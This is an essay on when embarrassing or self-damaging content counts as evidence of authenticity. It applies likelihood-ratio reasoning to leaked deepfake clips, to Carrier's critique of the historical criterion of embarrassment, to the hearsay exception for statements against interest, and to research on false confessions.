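Unflattering content counts against authenticity once hostile forgers produce more than about 10 percent of the fakes. Even if nine out of ten forgers admired the politician, being embarrassing would not make a clip more likely to be genuine, because the few hostile forgers would produce nearly all the embarrassing fakes.

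The 10 percent threshold holds only if genuine clips reach the public more or less at random, which is unlikely on social media, where people share whatever is scandalous. If 60 percent of the genuine clips in circulation were unflattering, hostile makers would have to produce about two-thirds of the fakes before unflattering content made a clip less likely to be genuine.

Fakes can also become more common without any change in who makes them. Suppose friendly sources release 900 genuine recordings and 100 fakes, so the prior odds that a recording is genuine are 9 to 1. If 90 of the genuine recordings and one of the fakes are unflattering, the odds that an unflattering recording is genuine are 90 to 1. If friendly sources then make ten times as many fakes, 10 of the 1,000 will be unflattering. The prior odds fall to 0.9 to 1 and the final odds to 9 to 1. The likelihood ratio is still 10,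 so unflattering content is as strong a sign of authenticity as before, but a viewer who relies on it will be wrong one time in 10 instead of one time in 91.

A surge in fakes that are easier to make would probably also change who makes them. Suppose 5 of the original 100 fakes came from hostile makers. The odds that an unflattering recording is genuine would be about 16 to 1 before the surge. If all 900 new fakes came from hostile makers, there would be about 815 unflattering fakes and the same 90 genuine recordings, so the odds would fall to about 1 to 9. Both the starting odds and the likelihood ratio would have dropped.

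Strange content can still support a record when several people report it independently. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's *Testimony* (2003) examines "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which an implausible report from several independent witnesses can inspire more confidence than a plausible one. If two guests at a private dinner separately report the same bizarre insult, they are unlikely to have invented the same words by chance. The same reasoning would apply equally well to a bizarre compliment. It fails if the witnesses copied each other, so a hundred accounts reposting one clip count as a single witness.

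### Carrier's criticism of the criterion

The historian Richard Carrier, who doubts that Jesus existed, has used Bayes' theorem to attack the criteria that biblical scholars use. In *Bayes' Theorem and the Modern Historian*, Carrier (2012) says a historian should ask three questions about any explanation. How likely was it at the start, judging by what has usually been true in similar cases? How well does the evidence fit if the explanation is true? How well does the evidence fit if some other explanation is true?

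In Carrier's view, the criterion of embarrassment lets scholars skip most of this work. They notice that a story is awkward and conclude that it is true, without seriously considering why someone might have made it up. They also have no way to decide how many criteria a story must meet before they should believe it, or how to weigh evidence on both sides. Bayes' theorem provides a way to do both. If two independent pieces of evidence have likelihood ratios of 10 and 3, together they multiply the odds by 30.

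Carrier's favourite counterexample is Attis, a god whose myth included his castration and whose priests castrated themselves. Educated Romans found this disgusting, and it embarrassed the cult, but its followers kept telling the story. Nobody concludes that a god was really castrated, so the example shows that a group can invent and cherish something outsiders find shameful. It is less damaging to a careful version of the criterion, because the story was not meant for educated Romans. In a later reply to a critic, Carrier accepts that an argument from embarrassment could in principle be sound, though he had yet to see one that supported the existence of Jesus.

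He agrees with Meier that the criterion fails for the cry from the cross, and thinks Mark probably invented the cry. An author modelling the scene on Psalm 22 would probably quote the psalm, but it would be a coincidence if Jesus had really spoken its opening line, though less of one if Jesus was praying a psalm he knew.

Carrier thinks Meier is wrong about the baptism. He argues that Mark shows no embarrassment about it and had good reasons to invent the story, since it gives Jesus a famous forerunner and washes away his sins just before God adopts him as a son. Carrier also says that neither Mark nor Paul describes Jesus as sinless from birth, though Paul does say that Jesus knew no sin.

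Carrier's most useful point is that P(unflattering | genuine), which Meier neglects, is also low. If the baptism had really happened and Mark had found it embarrassing, he could have left it out, as the Gospel of John does. This doesn't defeat the criterion by itself, since 0.10 divided by 0.01 still gives a ratio of 10. But Carrier adds that almost any reason Mark had for including a true story would also have been a reason to invent it. If so, the two probabilities rise and fall together and the ratio stays near 1.

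Mark's readers may already have known about a real baptism, which would have given him at least one reason to include it that would not apply equally to a story he had just made up. Carrier concludes that Mark probably invented the baptism, but he allows that independent evidence of a link between Jesus and John could reverse that conclusion. Meier offers evidence of that kind when he argues that John's practice of baptism passed through Jesus to the Church.

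### Can anyone estimate these probabilities?

Many of Carrier's critics accept the theorem but object to the numbers he puts into it. Carrier quotes a blogger called Ian, who applies mathematics to the study of evolution and complains that people who use the theorem in history "feed in random guesses and pretend the output is meaningful". Ian cannot see how anyone would calculate the probability that the New Testament would exist if Jesus did, and he warns that small errors in the inputs soon make the answer useless.

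Other critics doubt that the relevant frequencies exist. The philosopher C. Behan McCullagh raised this objection with Carrier, using the death of King William II of England as an example. William's brother Henry seized the royal treasure very quickly afterwards, which some have taken as a sign that Henry had plotted to kill him. McCullagh said the connection between the plot and the seizure is rational and does not depend on how often such things happen. Carrier answered that anyone who calls Henry's speed "unusual" has already made a claim about frequency.

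In *On Doing History with Jesus, Bayes and Carrier* (2025), Neil Godfrey, a blogger who favours using Bayes' theorem for many questions, doubts that historians have a set of comparable royal successions in mind, even unconsciously. He thinks they know how England was governed and can infer that Henry must have prepared in advance. Even if they listed similar cases, they would struggle to show that those cases were similar enough to Henry's.

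The theorem's record in biblical studies is also discouraging. The philosopher Richard Swinburne used it to argue that Jesus very probably rose from the dead, and Carrier used it to argue that he probably never lived. Daniel Gullotta, who reviewed Carrier's work in 2017, wondered whether this was "fatally telling". Godfrey (2017), in *How Bayes' Theorem Proves the Resurrection*, blames Swinburne's inputs, especially his principle that testimony should be believed unless there is evidence against it. The New Testament scholar James McGrath, in *Mythicist Math*, likewise objects to Carrier's use of the theorem, not to Bayesian reasoning itself. These defences are fair, but they mean that the theorem can't settle a dispute between people who disagree about the inputs.

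Carrier answers that historians cannot avoid estimating probabilities. A historian who calls a story "implausible" has already made an estimate, and writing down the estimate lets other people challenge it. Historians don't need precise figures, because they can use limits that are surely wide enough. For example, Carrier doesn't know the exact chance that a plane will crash into his house tomorrow, but he knows it is below 1 in 100.

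Setting upper and lower limits on the probabilities for unflattering recordings shows that both sides have a point. In the press office case, suppose that between 5 and 20 percent of genuine recordings are unflattering, compared with between 0.5 and 5 percent of fabricated ones. The likelihood ratio could then be anything from 1 to 40, and a recording that started at even odds could have anywhere from a 50 to a 98 percent chance of being genuine. That range is too wide to be much use, so Ian's complaint is justified here.

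The result is different when the source is hostile. If 30 to 90 percent of the opponents' genuine leaks are unflattering, and 80 to 100 percent of their fakes are, the likelihood ratio is between 0.3 and about 1.1. Anywhere in that range, the fact that the clip is unflattering gives almost no support to its authenticity. Rough estimates are enough to reject a bad argument from embarrassment, even when they are too rough to measure the strength of a good one.

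### Why two viewers can disagree

People who watch the same clip can reach very different odds without making an arithmetic mistake. Suppose an anonymous account posts a video of a senator mocking disabled veterans, and three viewers all start at even odds that it is genuine.

A neutral viewer thinks that 10 percent of genuine clips of this senator are about as unflattering as this one, and that hostile makers produce 5 percent of the fakes. If the fakes match those in the table, the likelihood ratio is about 1.8 and the clip has a 65 percent chance of being genuine. One of the senator's supporters thinks that only 2 percent of genuine clips would look this bad and that hostile makers produce half the fakes. The ratio is then about 0.04, and the chance falls to 4 percent. An opponent agrees with the neutral viewer about forgers but believes the senator is often this cruel, and thinks that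 40 percent of genuine clips would look this bad, which gives the clip an 88 percent chance of being genuine.

All three followed the rule, and they would differ even more if they had also started from different odds. Similarly, in a review that Carrier quotes at length, the philosopher of history Aviezer Tucker suggests that scholars of Jesus disagree partly because they start with different probabilities and partly because they trust different sources.

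A viewer can follow the rule and still be biased. The supporter may know the senator well, or may have chosen estimates that make the clip look fake because they don't want it to be real. One way to check is to swap the parties. If the supporter thinks that enemies make half the fakes of this senator but only a twentieth of the fakes of the senator's rival, and can't explain the difference, the estimates are biased.

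Strong shared evidence should bring the viewers closer together. Suppose the senator's own office releases the full recording, and all three agree that this is 1,000 times more likely if the clip is genuine. The supporter's odds rise from about 0.04:1 to about 44:1, a 98 percent chance, and the others become almost certain. A newspaper's confirmation might not have the same effect. A supporter who believes the paper would confirm any story that hurt the senator will assign its report a ratio close to 1, so their odds will hardly change.

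Tucker also worries that some historians of Jesus keep their starting beliefs when the evidence should have changed them. A viewer makes the same mistake if they accept that the senator's office released the recording, agree that this is strong evidence, and still give the clip a 4 percent chance of being genuine.

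## Which costs made fakes rare, and which has generative AI removed?

The number of fake recordings, and the share made by enemies of the person shown, depend partly on the cost to the forger. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) attributed people's general trust in video and audio partly to this cost. Recordings were slow and expensive to fake, whereas anyone could make up a spoken statement. But a cost deters forgers only if they bear it themselves and it exceeds what they hope to gain.

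### When a cost keeps people honest

Economists and biologists study this problem as signalling. A costly signal is one that people can trust because faking it costs more than it gains. In a 1973 paper on hiring, the economist Michael Spence imagined employers who could not tell able applicants from weaker ones. If able people find a degree easier to earn, employers can use degrees to pick them out, even if the courses teach nothing useful. This works when the higher salary is worth the effort of studying for able students but not for weaker ones.

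In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi gave a similar explanation of the peacock's tail. The tail takes energy to grow and makes the bird easier to catch, so a large one is evidence of a strong male. Many biologists were sceptical until 1990, when Alan Grafen showed mathematically that such a signal can stay honest if the same display burdens weak males more than strong ones. Some still question how much the idea explains. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares and Artiga, 2022) notes that an honest signal can even be easy to produce, provided that faking it is harder. Recordings used to be like this, since an honest witness only had to press a button and a forger had to do more work.

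People can trust a signal when:

cost of an honest signal < benefit if people believe it < cost of a fake

Suppose a campaign worker would gain $10,000 if the public believed a video of a rival candidate accepting a bribe. Filming a bribe that happens in front of the worker costs $100, while staging one with actors and visual effects costs $50,000. The worker would profit from filming a real bribe but lose money by faking one, so viewers have good reason to think the video is real. If software cuts the cost of a fake to $50, the worker profits whether or not there was a bribe, and viewers can no longer treat the cost of faking as evidence that the video is real.

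Even a cost of $50,000 would not have deterred a campaign that expected to gain a million. In 1871, after the French army crushed the Paris Commune, a revolutionary government that had held the city for two months, the portrait photographer Eugène Appert sold faked pictures of the communards' atrocities. *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) describes how he posed actors, replaced their heads with those of real communards, set the figures against photographs of real streets and retouched the result by hand. This took a lot of work, but the prints and postcards sold widely.

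Spoken accusations are at the other extreme, because a false one takes no more effort than a true one. Economists call such messages cheap talk. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that listeners can still learn from a speaker who wants roughly what they want, but that the messages become vaguer as the two sides' interests diverge, and eventually worthless. A diner can learn a lot from a friend who says a restaurant is bad, but voters can learn much less from a campaign worker who says a rival takes bribes, because the worker wants them to believe it whether or not it is true.

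Navin Kartik, another economist, modelled the cases in between, where lying costs something and bigger lies cost more. Speakers in his model exaggerate and listeners allow for it, so listeners still learn some of the truth. As the cost of lying falls towards zero, the model comes to resemble cheap talk, and generative AI has lowered that cost for video.

### Who pays for the embarrassment

Embarrassing content is no harder to fake than flattering content, but it damages the subject's reputation. When a rival's staff leak a clip, they benefit from that damage.

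A more damaging clip is more tempting to fake. If a clip of a small blunder is worth $2,000 to the leaker and a clip of a racial slur is worth $40,000, a production cost of $10,000 would deter someone from faking the blunder but not the slur.

Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, reaches a similar conclusion without an economic argument. He points out that a forger can make a politician utter a slur as easily as a platitude, but has far more reason to choose the slur. In his view, convincing fakes threaten viewers' knowledge when they are likely to appear, and that likelihood depends on people's motives as well as their abilities. A society with the best software could still trust its videos if nobody in it wanted to deceive.

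Harris also argues that counting existing fakes is not enough. He imagines that a politician's opponents are about to fake a video of the politician using a slur, but drop the plan when a genuine one turns up. No fake exists, and viewers who believe the genuine video are right. But they could easily have believed a fake instead, so it is doubtful that they know what the politician said.

When the subject is also the source, the loss of reputation falls on the person who decides whether to release the record. Even then, this loss works differently from Spence's degree. A false confession hurts the speaker as much as a true one if people believe it, so the harm alone does not separate honest speakers from liars, and the difference has to come from what they gain by confessing. Someone who did cheat a friend may confess out of guilt, or because the friend is about to tell everyone. Someone who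 did not cheat has neither reason and would need some other reward to make the damage worthwhile.

### What a forger still has to pay

Generative AI has greatly reduced the cost of producing a fake. For a leaked scandal, though, this cost may never have been very high. Audiences expect secret recordings to look and sound bad, so a forger before AI might have managed with a skilled mimic and a poor microphone. *Deepfakes and Political Misinformation in U.S. Elections* (Sorell, 2022) describes a tape that the actress Ambra Battilana Gutierrez made with a hidden microphone, on which the film producer Harvey Weinstein appears to admit touching her breast the day before. Sorell argues that the poor sound made the tape more convincing as evidence because it fitted the way she recorded it, and that a polished recording can look staged.

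A forger also risks exposure. The campaign worker's fake now costs only $50 to make, but suppose the worker would lose $100,000 in fines and future earnings if anyone traced it. If the chance of that is 20 percent, the expected penalty is $20,000, twice the benefit, and the fake is again not worth making. If the worker posts the video from an anonymous account and the chance drops to 1 percent, the expected penalty is $1,000 and the fake is worth making.

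AI has probably also made exposure less likely. The $50,000 version needed actors and technicians, any of whom could have talked to a reporter, but one person can make the $50 version alone.

Legal penalties for fakes remain. Before the 2024 US election, people in New Hampshire received automated calls in which a fake Joe Biden urged them not to vote. The consultant behind the calls faced criminal charges and a large fine, according to Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) in *Deepest Fakes*. They doubt, however, that every state law against political deepfakes will survive a First Amendment challenge on free-speech grounds. They also expect AI to eventually produce "deepest fakes", which cost nothing to make and can't be told from genuine recordings. Any ban on those would be very hard to enforce.

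Professional penalties have not changed much either. A press photographer can lose their career for faking a picture, but someone who posts from an anonymous account doesn't face that risk.

Finally, a forger has to get the fake to the right people. Sorell thinks this is the main obstacle to swinging an election with deepfakes. A campaign needs to know which voters are undecided, what worries them that week and which media they use, and face-swapping software doesn't provide this information. Many amateurs working separately might even undermine each other, because a flood of scandalous clips of one candidate would make each one less believable.

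This is a good argument about elections, but a forger who only wants to disgrace someone needs much less. The audio of Karen Bass, whoever made it, drew a public denial from the mayor within a day.

### Fallis on what videos tell us

*The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, by the philosopher Don Fallis, is the best-known account of how easily made fakes affect knowledge. His argument applies to genuine videos too. In effect, he applies a likelihood ratio to the event itself: the more likely a video is to exist if the event happened than if it did not, the more information it carries.

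He takes this idea from Brian Skyrms, a philosopher who studies how signals evolve. Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how far it moves probabilities. For a video of a bribe, the measure is:

information = log₂ [ P(bribe, given the video) / P(bribe) ]

The result is in bits, and a video carries one bit for every time it doubles the probability of the bribe.

Matthews and Kidd, in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Deepfakes*, report that Fallis uses the example of a politician taking a bribe. In a version with invented numbers, 100 out of 1,000 politicians have taken a bribe, and real videos show 20 of them doing it. Faking is expensive, so only one of the 900 innocent politicians is the victim of a fake. A viewer who sees one of these 21 videos and cannot tell whether it is real should think there is a 95 percent chance that the politician took a bribe, up from 10 percent before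 seeing it. That increase is about 3.3 bits of information.

Once faking becomes easy, forgers make videos of 45 of the innocent politicians. The 20 genuine videos are now among 65, so the chance that the politician in any one video took a bribe is only 31 percent. Each video carries about 1.6 bits of information, half as much as before. If forgers targeted 180 of the innocent politicians, the chance would fall to 10 percent, the same as before anyone saw a video, and the videos would carry no information.

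Even if nobody believes a fake, a careful viewer who knows how common fakes are will learn less from a genuine video than they once could have.

Sorell objects that Fallis treats all deepfakes alike. An educational film might use a synthetic Franklin Roosevelt to re-enact things Roosevelt really did, and thousands of copies of it would not harm anyone's knowledge. Fakes of an obscure Moldovan actor make no difference to people who have never heard of him. Harris likewise observes that pornographic deepfakes, which were the vast majority when he wrote, do not make a video of a politician giving a speech less trustworthy.

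These limits are sensible, and they make the total number of deepfakes a poor guide to the problem. But they don't apply to a leaked clip of a rival candidate. Voters know who the candidate is, the clip appears where they will see it, and it shows what a hostile forger would want to show. Sorell accepts that misinformation about well-known politicians is more likely to do damage than misinformation about people nobody follows.

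### Recordings as a check on what people say

Fallis is concerned with what people learn from recordings, whereas Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, worries about what they learn from one another. Most of what anyone knows comes from other people's testimony, and she argues that recordings help keep that testimony reliable.

Sometimes a recording shows that a statement was false. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had helped cover up the Watergate break-in, until he had to hand over a tape of himself ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter, who then released a recording she had made on her phone. Fukuda said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his because "I can only hear my voice through my own body". The public did not believe him,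 and he soon resigned.

Rini thinks recordings do even more good when nobody plays them. People know that a camera or phone may have caught what they are describing, so they have a reason to describe it accurately. In Kartik's terms, the possibility of a recording raises the cost of lying. If liars can dismiss any recording as a deepfake, that cost falls, and the liar's dividend extends to ordinary speech.

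Rini imagines Nixon claiming that someone had made the tape with voice-editing software. That excuse might not work even today, because Nixon's own system recorded the tape and he handed it over himself. Fukuda would have a better chance with the same excuse, since his accuser supplied the recording.

Sorell thinks Rini exaggerates how much recordings affect everyday honesty. A man in a bar who leaves a voicemail saying he is at the office has recorded his own lie, but he won't worry about it if the message is for a casual acquaintance. If the police stop him on his way home, he may admit he has been drinking, but probably because of what they can do to him and not because a camera filmed him leaving. Sorell concludes that recordings restrain people who expect someone to use their words against them.

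He is probably right about the man in the bar. But politicians are among the people he says do watch their words, so his reply doesn't resolve Rini's worry for leaked clips. The worry also applies to the leaker. If other guests were filming too, their videos could disprove a person's claim to have filmed a candidate's outburst at a fundraiser. That risk is smaller if the leaker can call those videos fake.

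Habgood-Coote suggests that we can check different people's accounts against one another even if video becomes no better than testimony. This could work well for a fundraiser with 200 guests, but it offers little help with a phone call between two people who now tell different stories.

### Signals that survive cheating

Atencia-Linares and Artiga reply to Fallis with examples from nature, where animals keep using signals despite a good deal of cheating. They describe four things that help keep signals honest, including shared interests, the cost of producing the signal, and punishment. Nestlings beg honestly because they and their parents both want the hungry ones to get food. The peacock's tail is an example of a signal that is costly to produce. Rhesus monkeys punish a companion who finds food and fails to call the others by harassing it.

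The fourth is a physical limit on what the animal can do. When funnel-web spiders compete for a web, they judge each other's weight by how the web vibrates, and a light spider can't shake it like a heavy one. A scientist fooled the spiders, but only by attaching a weight to the lighter one's back.

Little of this protects viewers of a leaked clip. The leaker wants the rival to lose whether or not the clip is genuine, so the leaker and the viewers have no shared interest in the truth. Cameras used to impose a physical limit because they could record only the light that reached them. Generative AI removes that limit for the forger, as the scientist's weight did for the spider, and is much easier to get. The production cost has fallen too. The remaining deterrent is punishment, which requires someone to find out who made the clip.

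Atencia-Linares and Artiga also make an argument about the animals that receive the signals. Some flowers look as if they contain pollen but have none. If an insect loses little by visiting a fake flower and would lose a lot by passing over a real one, it should keep visiting even when most of the flowers are fake. If it gains 10 units of energy from a real flower and loses 1 on a fake one, visiting is worthwhile as long as more than one flower in 11 is real.

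A reporter who receives leaked clips is in much the same position as the insect. Checking a clip may take an afternoon, and a real scandal could make the reporter well known, so clips are worth checking even if nine in ten are fake. Leaked videos might therefore keep their place in public life. But a reporter's willingness to check them gives voters no reason to believe any of them, just as the insect's repeated visits don't make the next flower likely to contain pollen.

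Atencia-Linares and Artiga add that cheats also need the system to work. Harmless milk snakes copy the stripes of venomous coral snakes, and they would lose their protection if predators stopped avoiding striped snakes. Forgers similarly depend on people trusting video. But a forger who releases one damaging clip gets all the benefit from it and suffers only a tiny share of the harm from lost public trust, so that harm is unlikely to deter anyone. Forgers might give up once trust had fallen so low that fakes were no longer worth making, but by then viewers would also be ignoring many genuine clips.

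### Professional norms and trusted sources

Habgood-Coote thinks philosophers have misunderstood why people trusted recordings. In his view, people trusted photographs because photographers and editors had rules about altering them and punished those who broke the rules. He doubts that the camera alone was ever enough to secure that trust.

The history supports him. In the 1860s William Mumler sold portraits that seemed to show the ghosts of dead relatives, made by exposing the same picture more than once. After he went on trial, a New York newspaper asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" By the 1890s, altering news pictures was so common that the editor of a photography magazine wrote that everybody did it. Reporters who wanted a reputation for accuracy then turned "faker" into an insult, and news photographers followed their example. Doctored news pictures became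 less common after the 1930s, although they were no harder to make.

Habgood-Coote concludes that deepfakes will reduce trust in video somewhat but will not destroy it. Part of his case is that most deepfakes are crude and hard to make, which was fair in 2022 but no longer is. His historical argument does not depend on this, since photographers in the 1890s could also fake pictures easily.

The leaked clip is a harder case for him, because its maker may not belong to any profession. Diamantis and colleagues raise this objection about courtrooms, where most people who offer videos as evidence are not professional videographers and may badly want to win. A campaign worker with a grudge is in a similar position. Professional norms can still help if the leaker gives the clip to a newspaper, whose editors have a reputation to protect.

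In *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, Harris similarly relies on trusted sources, arguing that the strength of video evidence has always depended on who presents it as well as what it shows. A video from a reputable news organisation is strong evidence, but one from an anonymous account is weak, however realistic it looks, unless a more reputable source backs it.

Harris is optimistic about video in general, but by his own standard a clip of a rival posted by an anonymous account deserves little trust. He also admits that people may trust the wrong sources, or refuse to trust good ones, especially when they want to believe what a video shows.

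Diamantis and colleagues point out that trusted news organisations still have to judge footage from strangers. Viewers can rely on a broadcaster, and the broadcaster can rely on what its own reporters film, but neither kind of trust helps its editors decide whether to believe a stranger who hands them a clip.

Diamantis and colleagues recommend treating such a video much as courts treat a witness. Courts have always heard from people who can easily lie and have strong reasons to, so they test what each witness says against the circumstances and the other side's evidence. An editor can ask the leaker where they were standing, why they were recording and who else was in the room, and then check the answers. If the leaker is anonymous and does not reply, the editor has only the clip, which a forger could have made for $50.

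## Do people invent things that make themselves look bad?

A campaign worker who leaks a clip of a rival loses nothing if the public believes it. Someone who admits to a crime has something to lose, so there is more reason to believe them. American courts rely on this reasoning within limits.

### Statements against interest

Courts usually don't let a witness repeat what someone said outside the courtroom as proof that it is true. The original speaker was not under oath, the jury can't watch them say it, and the other side can't cross-examine them. Lawyers call this hearsay.

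*Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, part of the Federal Rules of Evidence, includes an exception for statements against interest when the speaker is unavailable to testify. When the speaker made it, the statement must have been so contrary to their financial or property interests, so likely to defeat a legal claim of theirs, or so likely to expose them to a lawsuit or prosecution that a reasonable person in their position would have made it only if they believed it to be true.

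A New Jersey Courts report on evidence rules quotes the assumption behind the federal rule, that people do not make damaging statements about themselves "unless satisfied for good reasons that they are true". Historians who use the criterion of embarrassment assume much the same thing, but the legal rule is narrower because embarrassment alone is not enough. A man who tells a friend that he ran away from a fight has humiliated himself without risking his money, property or freedom. Judges must also consider how harmful a statement seemed when it was made, which guards against the mistake Meier nearly made with the prophecies that became awkward only after they failed.

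In criminal cases, harm to the speaker is not enough by itself either. Suppose a man is on trial for robbery, and his friend tells a neighbour, "I did it", then leaves the country. The friend seems to have harmed himself, but he may be lying to save the defendant and may never face the consequences. The rule therefore requires corroborating circumstances that clearly indicate the statement is trustworthy. According to a legal reference work on vLex, the rule originally required this only when the statement would help the accused. Since 2010, the requirement has also applied to statements offered by the prosecution.

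Courts disagreed about what evidence judges could consider, and some refused to look beyond the statement and how the speaker came to make it. An amendment listed in the American Association for Justice's *Rule Changes Effective Dec. 1, 2024* requires judges to consider any evidence that supports or undermines the statement. In the robbery case, the judge would now have to consider why the friend spoke up when he did and what he hoped to achieve, as well as whether any evidence placed him near the crime.

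### The part of a confession that blames someone else

People often make statements that damage both themselves and someone else. The leading case on such statements is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994).

A deputy sheriff stopped a rental car for weaving on the highway and found 19 kilograms of cocaine in the trunk. The driver, Reginald Harris, told a federal agent that the drugs belonged to Fredel Williamson. He said a Cuban had supplied them and he was supposed to leave them in a dumpster. When the agent began to arrange a trap there, Harris admitted he had made that part up. He now said Williamson had been travelling ahead of him in another car and had driven back past the search. Harris later refused to testify, so the agent repeated his story in court, and Williamson was convicted.

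The Supreme Court decided that the exception covers only the remarks that incriminate the speaker, not the rest of the confession. "One of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth," Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote, and she thought a truth that incriminates the speaker was especially persuasive. The driver gave up his only real defence by admitting he knew there was cocaine in the suitcase. But he risked little by saying it was Williamson's, and may have helped himself, because minor members of a conspiracy often get shorter sentences, especially if they help to catch the leaders.

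Justice Anthony Kennedy feared that this reading would make the exception almost useless. O'Connor answered that a remark can be damaging in context even if it sounds neutral. Someone who says "I hid the gun in Joe's apartment" has not confessed to a shooting but has told the police where to find the weapon.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and three colleagues would have excluded the whole confession. The police had caught the driver with enough cocaine for a sentence of at least 12 years, and denying that he knew about it would probably not have saved him, so he gave up very little by admitting it. Ginsburg's point applies well beyond drug cases, because how much an admission hurts the speaker depends on what would have happened without it. A minister who confesses to an affair the night before a newspaper reports it loses almost nothing by it.

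The driver may well have told the truth about Williamson. The luggage bore the initials of Williamson's sister, and the rental agreement listed Williamson as a second driver. But these facts count against Williamson whether or not the driver was willing to incriminate himself.

The same division is useful outside court. If a former aide says, "I carried bribes to the senator," the admission is some evidence that the aide handled bribes but much weaker evidence that the senator took them, particularly if the aide hopes for a lighter sentence or a book contract.

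### Innocent people who confess

People have falsely confessed even to murder, which would seem to be the clearest case of a statement that nobody would invent. In 1923 John Henry Wigmore, a leading authority on American evidence law, called false confessions "scarcely conceivable". The law professor Brandon Garrett quotes him in *Substance of False Confessions* (2010). By then, DNA tests had cleared 252 convicts, 42 of whom had falsely confessed to rapes and murders.

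The total has since grown to 455 DNA exonerations in the United States, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice at Duke University, where Garrett is faculty director. More than 100 of them, over a fifth, involved false confessions. The Innocence Project's *DNA Exonerations in the United States* puts the share at 29 percent for 1989 to 2020. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0*, a research review by Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025), explains that the Innocence Project counts cases in which a co-defendant confessed and implicated the innocent person, which is probably part of the reason its share is higher. The review also cites an American registry of more than 3,600 exonerations of all kinds, in which 13 percent of the innocent people had themselves confessed. In Europe, where a newer registry held 144 cases in May 2026, *European Exonerations* names false confessions as one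 of the leading factors.

These figures are shares of the people wrongly convicted, not the chance that a given confession is false. A person who confesses is also more likely to be convicted. The registries leave out innocent people who confessed but were cleared before trial, and others whose cases nobody reopened. Nobody knows the true rate of false confessions, but it is plainly high enough to show that Wigmore was wrong.

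In the registries, false confessions are more common for the worst crimes, the opposite of what we would expect if people weighed only the punishment. In the broader American registry, the share who confessed is 13 percent overall and 23 percent in homicide cases. Police presumably press harder for a confession when somebody has died, and the victim can't tell them who did it.

### What an innocent person gains

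Some people falsely confess without pressure from the police. About 200 people volunteered confessions after the kidnapping of the aviator Charles Lindbergh's baby in 1932. Kassin and colleagues mention people who wanted fame or felt a need to be punished, and a man who confessed to a murder to impress his girlfriend. The most common motive may be to protect the real culprit, as the friend in the robbery case would have been doing. In one study, 17 percent of young detainees said they had falsely confessed to police, and about half of those said they did it to protect someone else.

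Other innocent people confess to make an interrogation stop. After many hours in a small room, a suspect may care more about sleeping, making a phone call or going home than about a trial months away. Some also believe the truth will come out later.

American detectives often make confessing seem even less damaging. In the Reid technique, the most influential interrogation method in the United States, the detective declares that the suspect is guilty, cuts off denials and presents evidence, which may be invented. The detective then suggests excuses for the crime and offers a choice, such as "Are you a cold-blooded killer or was this an accident?" Either answer is an admission, but the second sounds much less harmful, so a suspect who no longer believes that a denial will work may choose it.

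In the Salem witch trials of 1692, confessing was the safer choice. Some 55 people confessed to witchcraft, while the court executed people who refused. Many confessed to save their lives, but a reader who knew only what they had said would think they were giving up their lives.

A few innocent suspects come to believe that they are guilty. Michael Crowe was 14 when someone stabbed his sister to death in her bed. After police confronted him with false evidence over several interrogations, he said, "I'm not sure how I did it. All I know is I did it." Prosecutors dropped the charges when his sister's blood turned up on a local drifter's clothes. The reasoning behind Rule 804 shows at best that speakers believe what they say, but under enough pressure people can believe something false, as Crowe's confession shows.

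Pressure can change the likelihood ratio of a confession, which is the share of guilty suspects who confess divided by the share of innocent suspects who do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that calm questioning gets confessions from 30 percent of the guilty and 1 percent of the innocent. The ratio is 30, so if a suspect was equally likely to be guilty or innocent beforehand, a confession raises the chance of guilt to about 97 percent. If harsh questioning raises the shares to 60 percent and 20 percent, the ratio drops to 3 and the chance of guilt after a confession to 75 percent. Detectives get twice as many confessions from guilty people, but each confession is much weaker evidence, even though its words and the damage they do to the speaker might be the same.

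### How jurors weigh a confession

Jurors could correct for this by giving a confession less weight when they know it was made under strong pressure. Kassin and Sukel (1997), in *Coerced Confessions and the Jury*, tested whether jurors do this. They gave 85 psychology students the transcript of a murder trial. In some versions the defendant confessed as soon as the police questioned him, and in others he confessed after an aggressive interrogation by a detective who displayed his gun. The judge either allowed the confession or told the jurors to disregard it. Another group read a version without a confession.

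The students recognised that the confession at gunpoint was less voluntary, and they said it had influenced them less. But they still convicted more often than students who had not read about a confession, even when the judge had struck the confession from the record.

This was a small study in which students read transcripts and did not have to deliberate or send anyone to prison, but later work supports its main result. Kassin and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of 83 separate samples, which found that mock jurors discount coerced confessions somewhat but still convict more often than when there is no confession. In another experiment with 132 experienced judges, most ruled that a high-pressure confession was coerced, yet it still substantially increased guilty verdicts among the group. However, Palo Alto University's *When innocent confess* notes that mock jurors in recent studies may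 be more alert to the problem.

People are slow to doubt a confession partly because they naturally trust statements against self-interest. They also tend to explain other people's actions by character rather than by circumstances, such as the pressure of an interrogation. Watching the confession may not help them recognize a false one. In a 2005 experiment, researchers filmed prisoners confessing to their real crimes and to crimes they had not committed. Neither students nor police investigators were good at telling the true confessions from the false ones, though the police were more confident.

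Jurors may also be impressed by how much the suspect seems to know. In nearly all the false confessions in the Wilson Center's database, prosecutors argued that the suspect had given details only the culprit could have known. George Whitmore, a 19-year-old who confessed to three murders and a rape in New York after 26 hours of questioning, gave accurate, unpublished details in a 61-page statement. On the day of two of the murders, he had been in New Jersey, watching Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech on television. Innocent suspects can pick up such details from the people questioning them. Researchers call this contamination, a term used in the title of Garrett's report on the new cases, *Confession Contamination and DNA Exonerations, 1989-2025* (2026).

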